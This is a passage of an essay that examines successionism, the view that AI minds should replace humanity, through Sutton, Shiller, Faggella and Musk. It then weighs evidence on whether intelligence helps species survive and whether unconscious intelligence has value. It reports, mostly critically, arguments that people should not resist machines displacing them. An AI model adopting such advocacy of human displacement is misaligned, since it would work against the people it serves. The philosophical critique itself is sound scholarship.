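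He also asks us to take the point of view of the universe. So far, intelligent beings have come about by *replication*, in which parents can make an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. In what Sutton calls the age of design, minds will come from designers who understand them and can therefore change them. He ranks this transition with the formation of stars and the beginning of life. This is a reason to value designed minds for something other than winning. But Patel described AI systems as "entities we don't fully understand", and today's developers can't explain much of what their systems learn from huge amounts of data. By Sutton's own standard, these systems are still rather like children, because their makers don't fully understand how their intelligence works.

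Samuel objects to appeals of this kind on the grounds that value is always value *to someone*. Stars and dust can't care what comes next, so replacing us with designed minds can't be better *for the universe*. The objection still allows things to have value beyond their usefulness, since a person may value a proof for its own sake. It also allows for valuable machines, because if artificial minds had experiences, their lives could be good or bad for *them*. Sutton would only have to base his case on what is good for the machines rather than for the universe.

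Sutton's last reason is that humanity's record is poor and we shouldn't feel entitled to a good future just because we were here first. Patel replied that a Russian who was fed up with the tsar should still have asked what kind of change was coming before supporting it. Calling the machines our offspring wouldn't settle the matter either, because we would be alarmed if the next generation of *humans* were going to be Nazis. Sutton answered that most people have no influence over atom bombs or governments anyway. That may be true, but it is also a reason to give them more influence.

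Sutton says that change should be voluntary, which is hard to combine with his first step, because people who can't agree on how to run the world probably won't agree to give it away. Succession would then either be delayed until an agreement that may never come, or somebody would impose it on those who object. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he proposed something gentler in one of his lectures, with people and machines pursuing different goals and both benefiting. But according to Truthdig, he has said that the machines may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist.

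### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who hosts a podcast about what should come after humanity, thinks only some successors would be acceptable. On the page for an episode with Sutton, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, he presents his project as asking how we should define and create a "worthy successor". He means an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He wants it to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers. A machine that merely overpowered us would not qualify, so he answers the worry about which minds win better than Page does.

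Faggella's standard depends on being able to rank minds. Kulveit quotes him describing a kind of AI that is "above man as man is above rodents". *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a draft book chapter from Stellenbosch University in South Africa, casts doubt on such rankings by arguing that there is no single scale of intelligence on which more is always better. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have very different abilities, which serve each animal well enough in its own surroundings. Extra intelligence might even harm an animal, because it uses energy and brings in more information to sort through.

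The chapter is mainly about whether superintelligent AI would solve problems such as climate change. The doubts it raises about current systems may soon be out of date, though its argument about scales doesn't depend on them. But the chapter allows that a system could in principle surpass us in every kind of intelligence, and Faggella could say that this is the successor he has in mind.

Faggella would still have to explain why greater intelligence means greater worth. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, but hardly anyone thought it was as far above him in worth as he is above a rat. We think Kasparov's life is worth more than a rat's partly because of his understanding, but also because of his friendships and hopes. A successor could be far better at physics than any person and have no friendships or hopes. Faggella also requires consciousness, so he doesn't think intelligence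 is enough either.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

The most careful case for succession is by the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argues as follows:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. We will be able to leave out the defects that evolution gave us, so artificial lives can be significantly better than human ones.
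3. Resources are finite, and would do more good if we spent them on artificial creatures instead of human beings.
4. Where we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively little cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Humanity could die out at comparatively little cost to the people alive at the time.
6. So once we can make such creatures, we should bring about our own extinction to make room for them.

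Shiller claims only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent" thing to do. He doesn't claim that we have a duty to do it, and he thinks people may have a right to decide for themselves what kind of children to have. He also opposes forcing replacement on anyone. Nobody would have to die early; each generation would have fewer children, or raise artificial children instead.

The second statement rests on the fact that natural selection promoted survival, not happiness. So we grow old and ill, we are often cruel to one another, and we want things we can't have. Shiller thinks a designer could leave all of this out.

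His fourth statement, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, is the argument's main moral premise. Suppose we burn so much coal that people in 2200 live badly. Our choice also affects which couples meet and when they have children, so most of the people alive in 2200 wouldn't exist if we had burned less, and they can't say that the coal made them worse off. Burning it still seems wrong, and Shiller infers that we should judge such choices by how well future people will live, whoever they are. If that gives us a reason not to make the future worse, he thinks it is hard to deny that we have a similar reason to make it better.

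Shiller compares this with the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. He sees no moral difference between choosing a healthier embryo and choosing an artificial child. But few couples think they should raise a stranger's embryo because it would probably be happier than theirs. If couples may prefer their own child to a happier one, it isn't obvious why humanity may not prefer human children to happier artificial ones.

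Most of the critics in the table below weren't replying to Shiller, but their views are incompatible with particular parts of his argument.

| What Shiller needs | Critic | The critic's view |
|---|---|---|
| We can make minds like ours in every way that matters | Kulveit | We understand consciousness and value too poorly to risk everything on this |
| Artificial lives would be much better than human lives | Kulveit | People could become much wiser and more capable than they are now |
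| We should improve future lives, whoever lives them | Williams | We may favour our own kind |
| A world with better lives is better, even if nobody alive benefits | Samuel | Value is always value to someone |
| Dying out would cost the living little | Scheffler | People would lose confidence in much of what they do |
| Humanity has no value that a replacement would lack | Frick | Humanity has final value, and we should help it last |

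Shiller replies to several of these objections. He calls doubt about artificial minds "very reasonable", but warns that it doesn't settle the moral question, so anyone who relies on it may have to reconsider when science improves. He accepts that medicine may make people better, but expects it to be easier to design a good life from scratch than to repair bodies not made for repair. He adds that even perfected people would need food and space, and that the last human beings needn't be lonely, because they would have each other and their artificial children.

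He also considers the idea that our imperfections make our lives deeper. He agrees that a life without obstacles might be meaningless, but points out that nobody teaches children to be bad with money so that they will enjoy financial security more later. If some obstacles are good for us, he argues, a designer could include those and leave out others, such as cancer.

Another objection is that humanity is worth keeping for the sake of diversity, as gorillas and blue whales are. Shiller answers that artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than people do. He adds that we could keep a token number of people in small communities. This concession weakens his conclusion more than he acknowledges. If eight million people, about a thousandth of the present population, lived as people do now, 99.9 per cent of the resources humanity uses would be free for artificial creatures. At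 most, then, finite resources are a reason for a much smaller humanity, not for extinction.

The last row of the table raises the hardest problem for Shiller. He says it isn't easy to see what value we have that artificial creatures couldn't have too, apart from being natural, and he thinks it would be arbitrary to make that our chief virtue. But something can be irreplaceable without having a unique quality. A father who loves his son for being kind doesn't want to exchange him for a kinder boy. G. A. Cohen, in "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011), argued that we often have reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists even when we could replace it with something better. He didn't think this reason was always decisive, so an enormous improvement might still outweigh it.

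A reader replying to *Alignment and Succession*, a critique of successionism, argued that anyone who specifies what determines value must accept that replacing humans might turn out to be best. This is true if the standard is something like total happiness, which something else could always meet better, but not for every standard, because what we value may include the particular people and customs we already have.

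Shiller's argument also gives only limited support to the claim that intelligence is valuable in itself, because his aim is to increase well-being. His artificial creatures would fall in love and appreciate beautiful theorems, but his principle would favour less intelligent creatures if they had better lives. Someone could accept the whole argument and still think that intelligence is only a means to living well.

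### Mattering, mattering more and giving way

Successionists and their critics often move quickly between three claims, each bolder than the last. The first is that artificial minds could matter morally, so mistreating them would be wrong. The second is that they could matter more than human beings. The third is that humanity should therefore give way to them.

We can accept that artificial minds could matter without accepting either of the bolder claims, just as we can accept that a neighbour matters as much as we do without having to give her our house.

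Suppose we also accept that some artificial minds would matter more than we do. If a fire trapped one of them and one of us, perhaps we should save the machine first. But that priority in an emergency wouldn't imply that humanity should give way. We would also need to show that there isn't room for both, and that people have no right to remain that outweighs the benefits of their going. Until someone builds the machines, we would also have to show that we have a reason to create them.

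Shiller's argument is better than most because he tries to supply these missing steps. He says only that artificial minds would have better lives. He doesn't need to claim that they matter more, and a person with a better life doesn't count for more than anyone else.

John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues instead that creating artificial minds could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. He draws on Scheffler's idea of an afterlife that consists of other people living on after us. If he is right, his argument gives us a reason to create artificial minds but no reason to stop having children.

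### Is "successionism" the right name?

Torres thinks the word "successionism" obscures how many people want something to take humanity's place. In the usual sense, successionists want us to build new, separate AIs that displace us, which Torres compares to an invasive species released on an island. Many others in Silicon Valley reject that but hope that people will turn themselves into something no longer human, for instance by merging with machines or copying their minds into computers. Torres objects that this could also end the human species as we know it, and that journalists who write only about successionists will miss it.

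Besides machines that outlive us, Moravec's book describes a robot surgeon that scans a conscious patient's brain layer by layer and replaces each layer with a simulation, until the patient's mind is running on a computer and the empty body dies. Whether the patient survives this is a separate dispute.

Torres also distinguishes a *coexistence view*, on which new kinds of mind would live alongside ordinary people, from a *replacement view*, on which they should take over entirely. Torres thinks coexistence is wildly implausible, because minds that far surpassed ours would have no use for us and would want the resources we consume. That prediction may be good, but it doesn't show that people who hope for coexistence secretly want replacement, since they may just be naive. Having no use for a species also doesn't always lead to eliminating it. People keep gorillas alive without having any use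 for them, though our record of treating them is poor.

"Giving way" can also mean losing power without dying out. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) discusses a scenario called "AI 2040", in which people willingly hand all power to trustworthy AIs that then create a utopia for them. Some critics call this disempowerment. The continuity view gives little reason to object, since humanity would survive, perhaps for much longer than it would have alone. Someone who values human thinking and choosing for their own sake has more reason to object.

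### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit mostly asks why people find successionism attractive, not whether it is true. An engineer who accepts that advanced AI might kill everyone, but is helping to build it anyway, would be under some strain if she wanted to think of herself as a good person. She might tell herself that the risk is small, or that it is better for responsible people to build AI than for others to do it. Or she might decide that it would be wonderful if AI replaced us, and so see herself as a hero.

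According to Kulveit, other pressures push in the same direction. People are sad at the thought of becoming obsolete, want to be on the winning side of history, and are used to technology making life better. They can also easily build a comforting story from ideas they already know. Environmentalists have made them feel guilty about what humanity has done to other species, civil rights movements have taught them to be suspicious of excluding anyone, and Moravec and Sutton have told them that AIs are our children.

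This is a plausible explanation, but it doesn't refute successionism. A patient may believe a lump is harmless because she can't bear the alternative, and still be right. One of Kulveit's readers complained that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit's account still gives us reason to discount successionism's popularity among people who build AI, since they would be tempted to believe it whether or not it was true.

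Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous, and gives his reasons in an appendix. His best reason is that although *some* kind of succession may be good one day, perhaps after a much wiser humanity has thought about it for a long time, it doesn't follow that the succession we are likely to get if we do nothing to prevent it would be good. Shiller's argument supports only the possibility of a good succession, because his artificial creatures have designers who know how to give them excellent lives. Kulveit adds that most people want their children to inherit the future, so anyone who wanted succession soon would probably have to use force or trickery to bring it about.

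### Musk's bootloader

Nobody has good figures on how many people want AI to replace humanity. The Wall Street Journal essay that Slashdot quotes calls this view "a niche position in the AI world" with some influential believers. But Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer, says in Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that he meets many people working in AI who think it would be good to wipe out people. There are now public events on the subject, including a symposium in New York in September 2025 that Samuel describes. In her article, Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, says he wants AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing".

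Musk's own position has become less clear. In a post of 3 August 2014, which Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes, he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and then hands over control. By early 2026, according to The News International's *Elon Musk* (2026), he was saying that humans are such a bootloader. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

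Torres collects several reactions to Musk's October post. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, took it to mean that the richest man in the world was ready to replace people with machines. Geoffrey Miller said that Musk's endgame was finally clear. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported more cautiously that Musk had recast his old warning as a possible success while keeping his concerns about safety. Months earlier, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, had concluded that Musk didn't seem very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent.

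In his post, Musk doesn't say that people should die out, and a bootloader normally stays on the computer after it has done its job. But a bootloader is valuable only because of what it starts, so the metaphor reverses the continuity view. If we are only a bootloader, humanity was worth having because it led to intelligence. Musk may have meant only that leading to intelligence would be a success for humanity, not its purpose, just as parents can call their daughter's career as a great scientist a success without thinking that producing her was the point of their lives.

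Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, took Musk to be saying that we are building a successor species. He noted that Musk had also recently suggested that AI models have moral patienthood, meaning that their interests count morally. If Musk is right about that, people should treat AI models decently, even if he is wrong about the successor species.

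## Whether intelligence helps a species last

The source version of the continuity view holds that intelligence is worth only what it adds to humanity's continuation. If that is right, we need evidence to know what intelligence is worth. Klotz says nobody has shown that general intelligence helps a species last, and that it may do the opposite. Most people assume the evidence is favourable because there are more than eight billion of us and we live on every continent, but he thinks this is premature. He doesn't claim that intelligence is worthless or that humanity is doomed.

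### Klotz's case

Klotz says a cheetah able to reason about evolution might conclude that speed is the most valuable trait. People who judge species by their technology make a similar mistake, because they have chosen a measure on which humans are bound to come first. He prefers to judge species by how long their lineages persist, which doesn't favour intelligent species.

*Homo sapiens* has existed for only about 300,000 years. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long, and sharks for over 400 million. Cyanobacteria, the microbes that first filled the air with oxygen, go back at least 2.7 billion years. None of these has general intelligence, so a lineage can last a very long time without it.

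Klotz also treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. The one that followed an asteroid strike 66 million years ago wiped out about 76 per cent of species, including all dinosaurs except birds. The survivors tended to be small, eat many kinds of food, and live in burrows or water. They included our ancestors, which were small insect-eaters with modest brains. Mammals' brains grew larger only afterwards, as mammals spread into places the dinosaurs had left. Small, adaptable animals also did best in the worst mass extinction, 252 million years ago. The most consistent advantage across such events was a wide geographical range, and palaeontologists don't list brain size among the factors that mattered.

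Klotz's most troubling argument is that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that threatens the species that uses it. People took about 290,000 years to invent farming, and only another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons. They may soon be able to engineer a catastrophic disease or build an AI they can't control. Klotz thinks the danger is inherent in intelligence, because the knowledge that lets a species cure a disease also lets it make a worse one. He expects even an AI with good values to carry the same danger. More tentatively, he suggests that civilizations may tend to destroy themselves soon after they become able to, which could explain why we have found no sign of intelligent life elsewhere.

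### One species against whole lineages

The comparison with horseshoe crabs is weaker evidence against intelligence than it seems, because *Homo sapiens* is one species and horseshoe crabs are a whole lineage. No species of horseshoe crab has lasted 450 million years. Many have gone extinct, and four are alive today. Our own lineage is just as old if we trace it back through apes and early mammals to fish.

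It would be fairer to compare humans with other species. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) gives figures for this. One high estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which implies that a typical species lasts about 560,000 years. A lower estimate of 0.4 implies 2.5 million years. The median for hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. At 300,000 years, our species is neither a success nor a failure by this standard. Klotz says that another 100 million years of human survival would only begin to count as meaningful evidence, but no mammal species has lasted nearly that long.

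Hominins seem to have died out faster than most mammals, which gives Klotz some support. Even Neanderthals, whose brains were about as large as ours, went extinct. But our ancestors probably helped drive some of these species to extinction, so their record may show only that living near an intelligent competitor is dangerous.

Klotz also chose his examples from lineages that survived. More than 99 per cent of all the species that ever lived are extinct, and hardly any of them could reason, so the horseshoe crab is a poor guide to how long unintelligent species usually last. Klotz admits this problem, and replies that some unintelligent lineages have lasted enormously long while no generally intelligent one has. That is true, but we know of only one generally intelligent lineage, and it is too new to have lasted that long.

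The mass extinctions are weak evidence for a similar reason. No animal alive at the time had general intelligence, so those events can't show whether it helps a species survive. Intelligence does give people several of the traits that helped the survivors. We eat almost anything, live nearly everywhere, and can dig shelters and fill them with food. *Extinction of the human species* adds that to end humanity, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments we inhabit, and leave the rest unable to support themselves or reproduce. On the other hand, we are large and breed slowly, which has usually made animals more vulnerable to extinction.

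Other traits can also endanger the species that have them. In the model of evolutionary suicide described earlier, a predator went extinct because it evolved a broader diet. Even cyanobacteria changed the air so much that they poisoned many other microbes, and some geologists think they set off an ice age that covered most of the planet. They survived it without any foresight. People can do such damage much faster, but they can also notice what they are doing and stop. We have only one example of a technological species and less than a century of experience with nuclear weapons, which is too little to tell whether such species usually stop in time.

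### Big brains in birds and mammals

Studies of animal brains cover many species, but they usually measure brain size relative to body size, which is only a rough guide to how well an animal can learn and solve new problems.

In *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, Sol, Székely and colleagues (2007) tested the idea that a large brain protects an animal by letting it change its behaviour when conditions change. They gathered yearly adult death rates for 303 wild populations of 224 bird species. Species with larger brains than expected for their weight had lower death rates, after allowing for differences between regions and between groups of related birds. The researchers estimated brain size from close relatives for 40 of the species, but leaving these out didn't change their conclusions.

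According to Harvard Gazette's *Big brains better for birds* (2007), between 6 and 12 per cent of cockatoos die each year, compared with about 35 per cent of willow ptarmigan and 50 per cent of spruce grouse. All three weigh about the same, but the cockatoos' brains are three to four times as large. Cockatoos and grouse differ in many other ways, including where they live and what hunts them, so the evidence comes from the whole sample rather than this comparison. The researchers cautioned that they hadn't proved that the birds survived by changing their behaviour. *Long life evolves in large brained bird lineages*, an analysis of 339 species, found evidence that larger brains lengthen birds' lives both directly and through other features of how they grow and breed.

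But a species whose members live longer isn't necessarily safer from extinction. In *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016) studied 474 species and scored each from 0 ("least concern") to 4 ("critically endangered") using the Red List, an international register of extinction risk. They used path analysis to compare 36 accounts of which traits affect which others, so that they could separate the direct effects of brain size from its effects through other traits. They allowed for body size and for the resemblance between related species.

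In the full sample, brain size had no detectable direct effect on a species' risk of extinction. But mammals with relatively large brains have longer pregnancies and wean their young later, and both traits were associated with greater risk. In one version of the analysis, a one-unit rise in the logarithm of weaning age raised a species' position on the model's risk scale by 0.51, with a 95 per cent credible interval (the range that probably contains the true figure) of 0.16 to 0.81. The figure for pregnancy length was similar, at 0.49. The estimated direct effect of brain size was 0.41, but its interval ran from −1.07 to 2.11, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative. In primates, however, larger brains were also directly associated with greater risk.

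Large brains slow breeding because they use so much energy. A human brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses nearly 20 per cent of the body's energy. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers bred guppies for brain size, and the large-brained fish had 19 per cent fewer offspring than the small-brained ones.

### Safer animals, more fragile species

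A trait can help each individual and still harm the species. In an invented example, 10 of every 100 adults in a clever species die each year, and at most 15 young grow up to replace them. In a duller species, 50 of every 100 adults die each year, but up to 70 young grow up. Adults are much safer in the clever species, but its population can grow by at most 5 per cent a year, while the duller species can grow by up to 20 per cent.

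If hunters then kill another 10 of every 100 adults in each species each year, the duller species can still grow by 10 per cent a year. The clever one shrinks by at least 5 per cent a year and halves about every fourteen years, even though its adults die at only a third of the rate of the duller species' adults.

As long as few adults die, parents who raise a few capable young may leave more descendants than parents who raise many less capable ones, so larger brains spread. Natural selection doesn't prevent this even if having few young would later leave the species vulnerable to new hunters, because selection can't act on a threat that hasn't arrived yet.

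This also limits what Klotz can infer from the mammal study. The Red List measures the danger species face now, most of which comes from people. Slower breeding went with greater danger among the 228 species in the sample that people hunt or otherwise exploit, but not among the 40 that suffer from habitat loss but not from hunting. Forty species are too few to settle much, however. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues think that natural selection favoured larger brains throughout mammals' history, and that large brains have become a disadvantage only under present conditions. Klotz leaves out this qualification when he uses the study as evidence about intelligence over evolutionary time.

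Older extinctions suggest the opposite, that larger brains may have helped mammals survive. In *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, when the climate was changing quickly and human hunters were spreading. After adjustment for body size and differences between the main mammal groups, the living species had brains 53 per cent larger on average. Adjusting more strictly for how closely the species were related reduced the difference to 14 per cent. Body size still mattered most, but a large brain may help explain why elephants survived when the relatively small-brained American mastodon did not.

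Both mammal studies could be right if a large brain helped against spears and a changing climate but doesn't help enough against guns and chainsaws. Large brains may also harm a species less than its slow breeding suggests. *Slowly but Surely*, a study of primates, found that young animals in larger-brained species are more likely to survive to adulthood, which can make up for their parents starting to breed later. But these species' populations still can't grow quickly, so they would recover slowly from a disaster.

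In birds, large brains don't seem to raise the risk of extinction. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues suggest that this may be because bird parents often share the work of feeding their young. Human mothers also get help, from fathers, grandmothers and neighbours. Hunter-gatherer women typically have a child every three or four years, whereas chimpanzees wait five or six. Cooperation, which takes a good deal of intelligence, has thus let people partly avoid the slow reproduction that usually comes with a large brain.

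### Do cleverer people have fewer children?

Some people worry that human intelligence undermines itself because clever people have fewer children. The evidence is mixed, and it has no bearing on anyone's worth, since a person with no children may do as much for humanity as the childless doctor did.

Martin Kolk and Kieron Barclay (2019) linked the scores of Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967 on the army's intelligence tests to records of their children. Men with higher scores had slightly more children. When they compared brothers, which removes the effects of anything brothers share, such as their parents' income, most of the difference was at the bottom of the scale. Men in the lowest-scoring group had 0.56 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, and men in the highest-scoring group had 0.09 more.

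Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2023), in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*, found much the same among Norwegian men born between 1950 and 1981. High scorers had children later but ended up with more, mainly because many men in the lowest-scoring group had none. Among men who already had several children, low scorers were more likely to have another.

These studies don't show that intelligence itself leads men to have children. Illness or disability can lower a man's test score and also make it harder for him to find a partner, and comparing brothers doesn't remove that problem if only one was ill. High scorers also tend to earn more, which may make them more attractive as husbands. Armies mostly tested men, so the results may not hold for women.

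Genetic research in Iceland suggests the opposite. Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017) scored 109,120 Icelanders on genetic variants that are more common among people who stay longer in education. People with higher scores had fewer children and had them later, even after accounting for how much education they had received. The effect was stronger in women. Among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. At that rate, a fall of one standard deviation would take a thousand years, though Kong and colleagues thought the full genetic effect might be two or three times as large as the part their score captured.

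The Icelandic study doesn't contradict the other two, because it measured something else, the genes that go with staying in education. These may affect patience or ambition as well as intelligence, and any of these traits might lead someone to put off having children. Education in Iceland also expanded enormously while the genetic score was falling, so we can infer little from such a slow genetic change about what people can learn.

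Humanity's continuation depends much more on how many children are born than on who has them. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the global average at about 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of countries were below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population with few child deaths replaces itself. The UN expected the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then fall.

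Intelligence partly caused this decline by giving us contraception and long years of schooling. But it also gave us medicine, which cut the number of births needed to keep the population steady. When half of all children died before adulthood, that took more than four births per woman, on average.

If the whole world dropped to 1.5 births per woman and stayed there, each generation would be about 71 per cent as large as the one before. Eight billion people would become one million after about 27 generations, or roughly 800 years. This could eventually end humanity, but people would have centuries to respond. It would also require every community, including those that now have large families, to have small ones the whole time. This supports a much weaker claim than Durano's, which is that humanity's extinction has already begun.

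### How long will the danger last?

Human-made dangers could end humanity much sooner. To see how much they matter, we first need to know how long humanity would probably last without them.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated the risk of human extinction from natural causes by looking at how long people have already survived, because nobody can list every natural hazard. If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the chance of surviving for *t* years is e^(−μt). At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, our species would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, their cautious figure for its age, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, then by the same reasoning the yearly risk is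 probably below 1 in 870,000.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that this record is evidence against a very high risk of extinction, even though nobody would be here to ask if our ancestors had died out. If the risk had been very high, they reason, most of the few species that survived to develop science would have done so early, and would look back on a shorter history than ours. The argument fails if science could not have developed in much less than 200,000 years. They think this unlikely, partly because some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

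None of this covers dangers our ancestors didn't face. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between 33 and 50 per cent. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if only one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everybody, the risk of extinction that year was still more than four times their most cautious upper limit for the yearly risk from natural causes.

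In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median expert gave humanity a 6 per cent chance of dying out by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave it 1 per cent. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the experts' figure comes to a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,260, and the superforecasters' to about 1 in 7,800. Nearly all of the forecast risk came from human-made dangers. These forecasts are only rough guides, because nobody can check them against past extinctions of humanity and they are older than most of the AI systems now in use.

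If a risk stays constant, the average survival time is one divided by the yearly risk. With a yearly natural risk of 1 in 87,000, the average is therefore 87,000 years. If we add the experts' estimate of human-made risk and assume it never ends, the average drops to about 1,240 years.

But the human-made risk may not last forever. Suppose it lasts for *T* years and then disappears, leaving only the natural risk. If *n* is the natural risk and *r* is the two risks added together, expected survival is

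(1 − e^(−rT)) / r + e^(−rT) / n

The first part is the average number of years we live through during the dangerous period. The second is the chance of surviving that period, multiplied by the 87,000 years we could then expect. If the period lasts a thousand years at the experts' rate, we have about a 45 per cent chance of surviving it. The first part is then about 700 years and the second about 39,000, for a total of roughly 40,000.

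| How long the human-made risk lasts | Expected survival at the experts' rate | Expected survival at the superforecasters' rate |
|---|---|---|
| No human-made risk | 87,000 years | 87,000 years |
| 100 years | 80,000 years | 86,000 years |
| 1,000 years | 40,000 years | 77,000 years |
| 10,000 years | 1,300 years | 27,000 years |
| Forever | 1,200 years | 7,100 years |

How long a risk of extinction lasts matters at least as much as how large it is. The superforecasters' estimate of the risk is about six times smaller than the experts', but if a risk of that size never ended, humanity could expect to last only 7,100 years. It could expect to last much longer if it faced the experts' higher risk for a thousand years and the risk then ended.

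The estimate of 87,000 years is probably too low because it uses an upper limit on the natural risk. If the natural risk were 1 in 870,000 a year and the danger continued at the experts' rate for only a century, we could expect to last 800,000 years. If that danger were permanent, we could still expect only about 1,260. So the lower the natural risk, the more years we lose by failing to control the dangers we create.

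Klotz thinks that intelligent species create such dangers faster than they learn to control them. If he is right, the dangerous period will be long, and intelligence will probably have shortened humanity's existence. If people bring the dangers under control within a century or two, the harm will be small, and what they have learned might outweigh it.

### What only intelligence can do

Klotz says the most compelling objection to his view is that intelligence can prevent extinctions. In September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres across, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. Horseshoe crabs have survived several mass extinctions but could not prevent any of them.

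Klotz answers that no intelligent species has yet shown that it can prevent its own extinction. This is fair, since an asteroid five kilometres across would have about 30,000 times the volume of Dimorphos. The benefit of deflecting asteroids that large is also smaller than it sounds, because they hit the earth only about once every six million years. Even if every one of them would kill everybody, one year of human-made risk at the experts' rate would equal nearly 4,800 years of risk from these asteroids. Deflecting them is worth doing, but it wouldn't come close to offsetting a permanent risk of nuclear war or engineered disease.

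Over a long enough time, though, a species needs intelligence to survive. The sun is slowly getting brighter, and in about a billion years it will probably make the earth too hot for animals. A species that can't leave the planet or shade it from the sun will then die out, even if it is well adapted to the sea floor.

To last, humanity would have to control the dangers it has made, and it has had some success. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today. This decline shows that people can sometimes reduce such dangers, though the remaining warheads are still enough for a terrible war, and there are newer dangers.

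Even if intelligence has been bad for humanity's chances overall, it wouldn't follow that we should now use less of it. The knowledge of how to make a bomb won't disappear if physicists retire, and we still need intelligence to deal with the dangers it helped create. A defender of the source version could consistently regret that our ancestors became so clever and believe that research on preventing wars and epidemics is some of the most valuable work anybody can do.

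Someone who accepts the source version would find it harder to say what most past thinking was worth. On that version, the discovery of how atoms split would turn out to have been a disaster if a nuclear war kills everyone in 2300, but a triumph if people instead use a nuclear explosive to push away a giant asteroid that year. The physicists of the 1930s would have understood the atom equally well in either case. Someone who values understanding for its own sake can say that the physicists' understanding was good without waiting to find out what happens in 2300.

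## Whether intelligence has value without consciousness

Suppose humanity has died out and machines have spread across the galaxy. They prove theorems that no person came close to proving, and they build telescopes as wide as moons to work out how the first stars formed. They learn, reason and solve new problems, so they are intelligent. But none of them has ever experienced anything. When a new star appears, they record, measure and explain its light without any experience of seeing it.

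In people, intelligence usually comes with conscious experience, so it is hard to tell which of the two we value. The people in Ross's better world were aware of what they understood, whereas the galaxy has understanding, or something very like it, without awareness. If the galaxy is still worth having, then using intelligence is valuable in itself. If it isn't, Shiller and Faggella are right to want our successors to be conscious.

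The galaxy might be good for the machines, as a holiday is good for the person who takes it. Or its existence might be good in itself, as people say about a cathedral, which doesn't benefit from existing. Heylighen's claim that only self-maintaining things have values of their own concerns what is good for the machines, and machines that repair and copy themselves might meet his standard.

### Hedonism, perfectionism and objective goods

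For a hedonist, a galaxy full of intelligence but without consciousness has the same value as a galaxy of bare rock. It contains no pleasure or pain, which are the only things a hedonist considers good or bad in themselves. A hedonist could still regret it, because happy creatures might have lived there instead.

Perfectionists disagree about which capacities it is good to develop. If they are the central *human* capacities, the machines don't obviously qualify. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), describe a broader version, on which any creature lives well by developing the capacities that make it the kind of thing it is. Their example is Voyager, an AI agent that plays the building game Minecraft. Each time it works out how to make a new item, it saves the instructions and uses them to make more complicated things. They think perfectionism suggests that such a system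 could eventually have a good deal of wellbeing. By that standard the theorem-provers live well, but so does a machine built to count blades of grass if it counts them well, so this version gives intelligence no special importance.

People who think knowledge and achievement are good in themselves have to decide whether a machine can have either without being conscious. Most theories of belief allow it. On one popular theory, to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were true, given what you want, and the machines that point the telescopes have many such dispositions. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks believing also involves dispositions to have certain experiences, which would make the machines borderline believers. If machines can have knowledge, one that has used the law of gravitation to explain the same six truths as Hurka's student gets the same 17 points under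 his scoring system.

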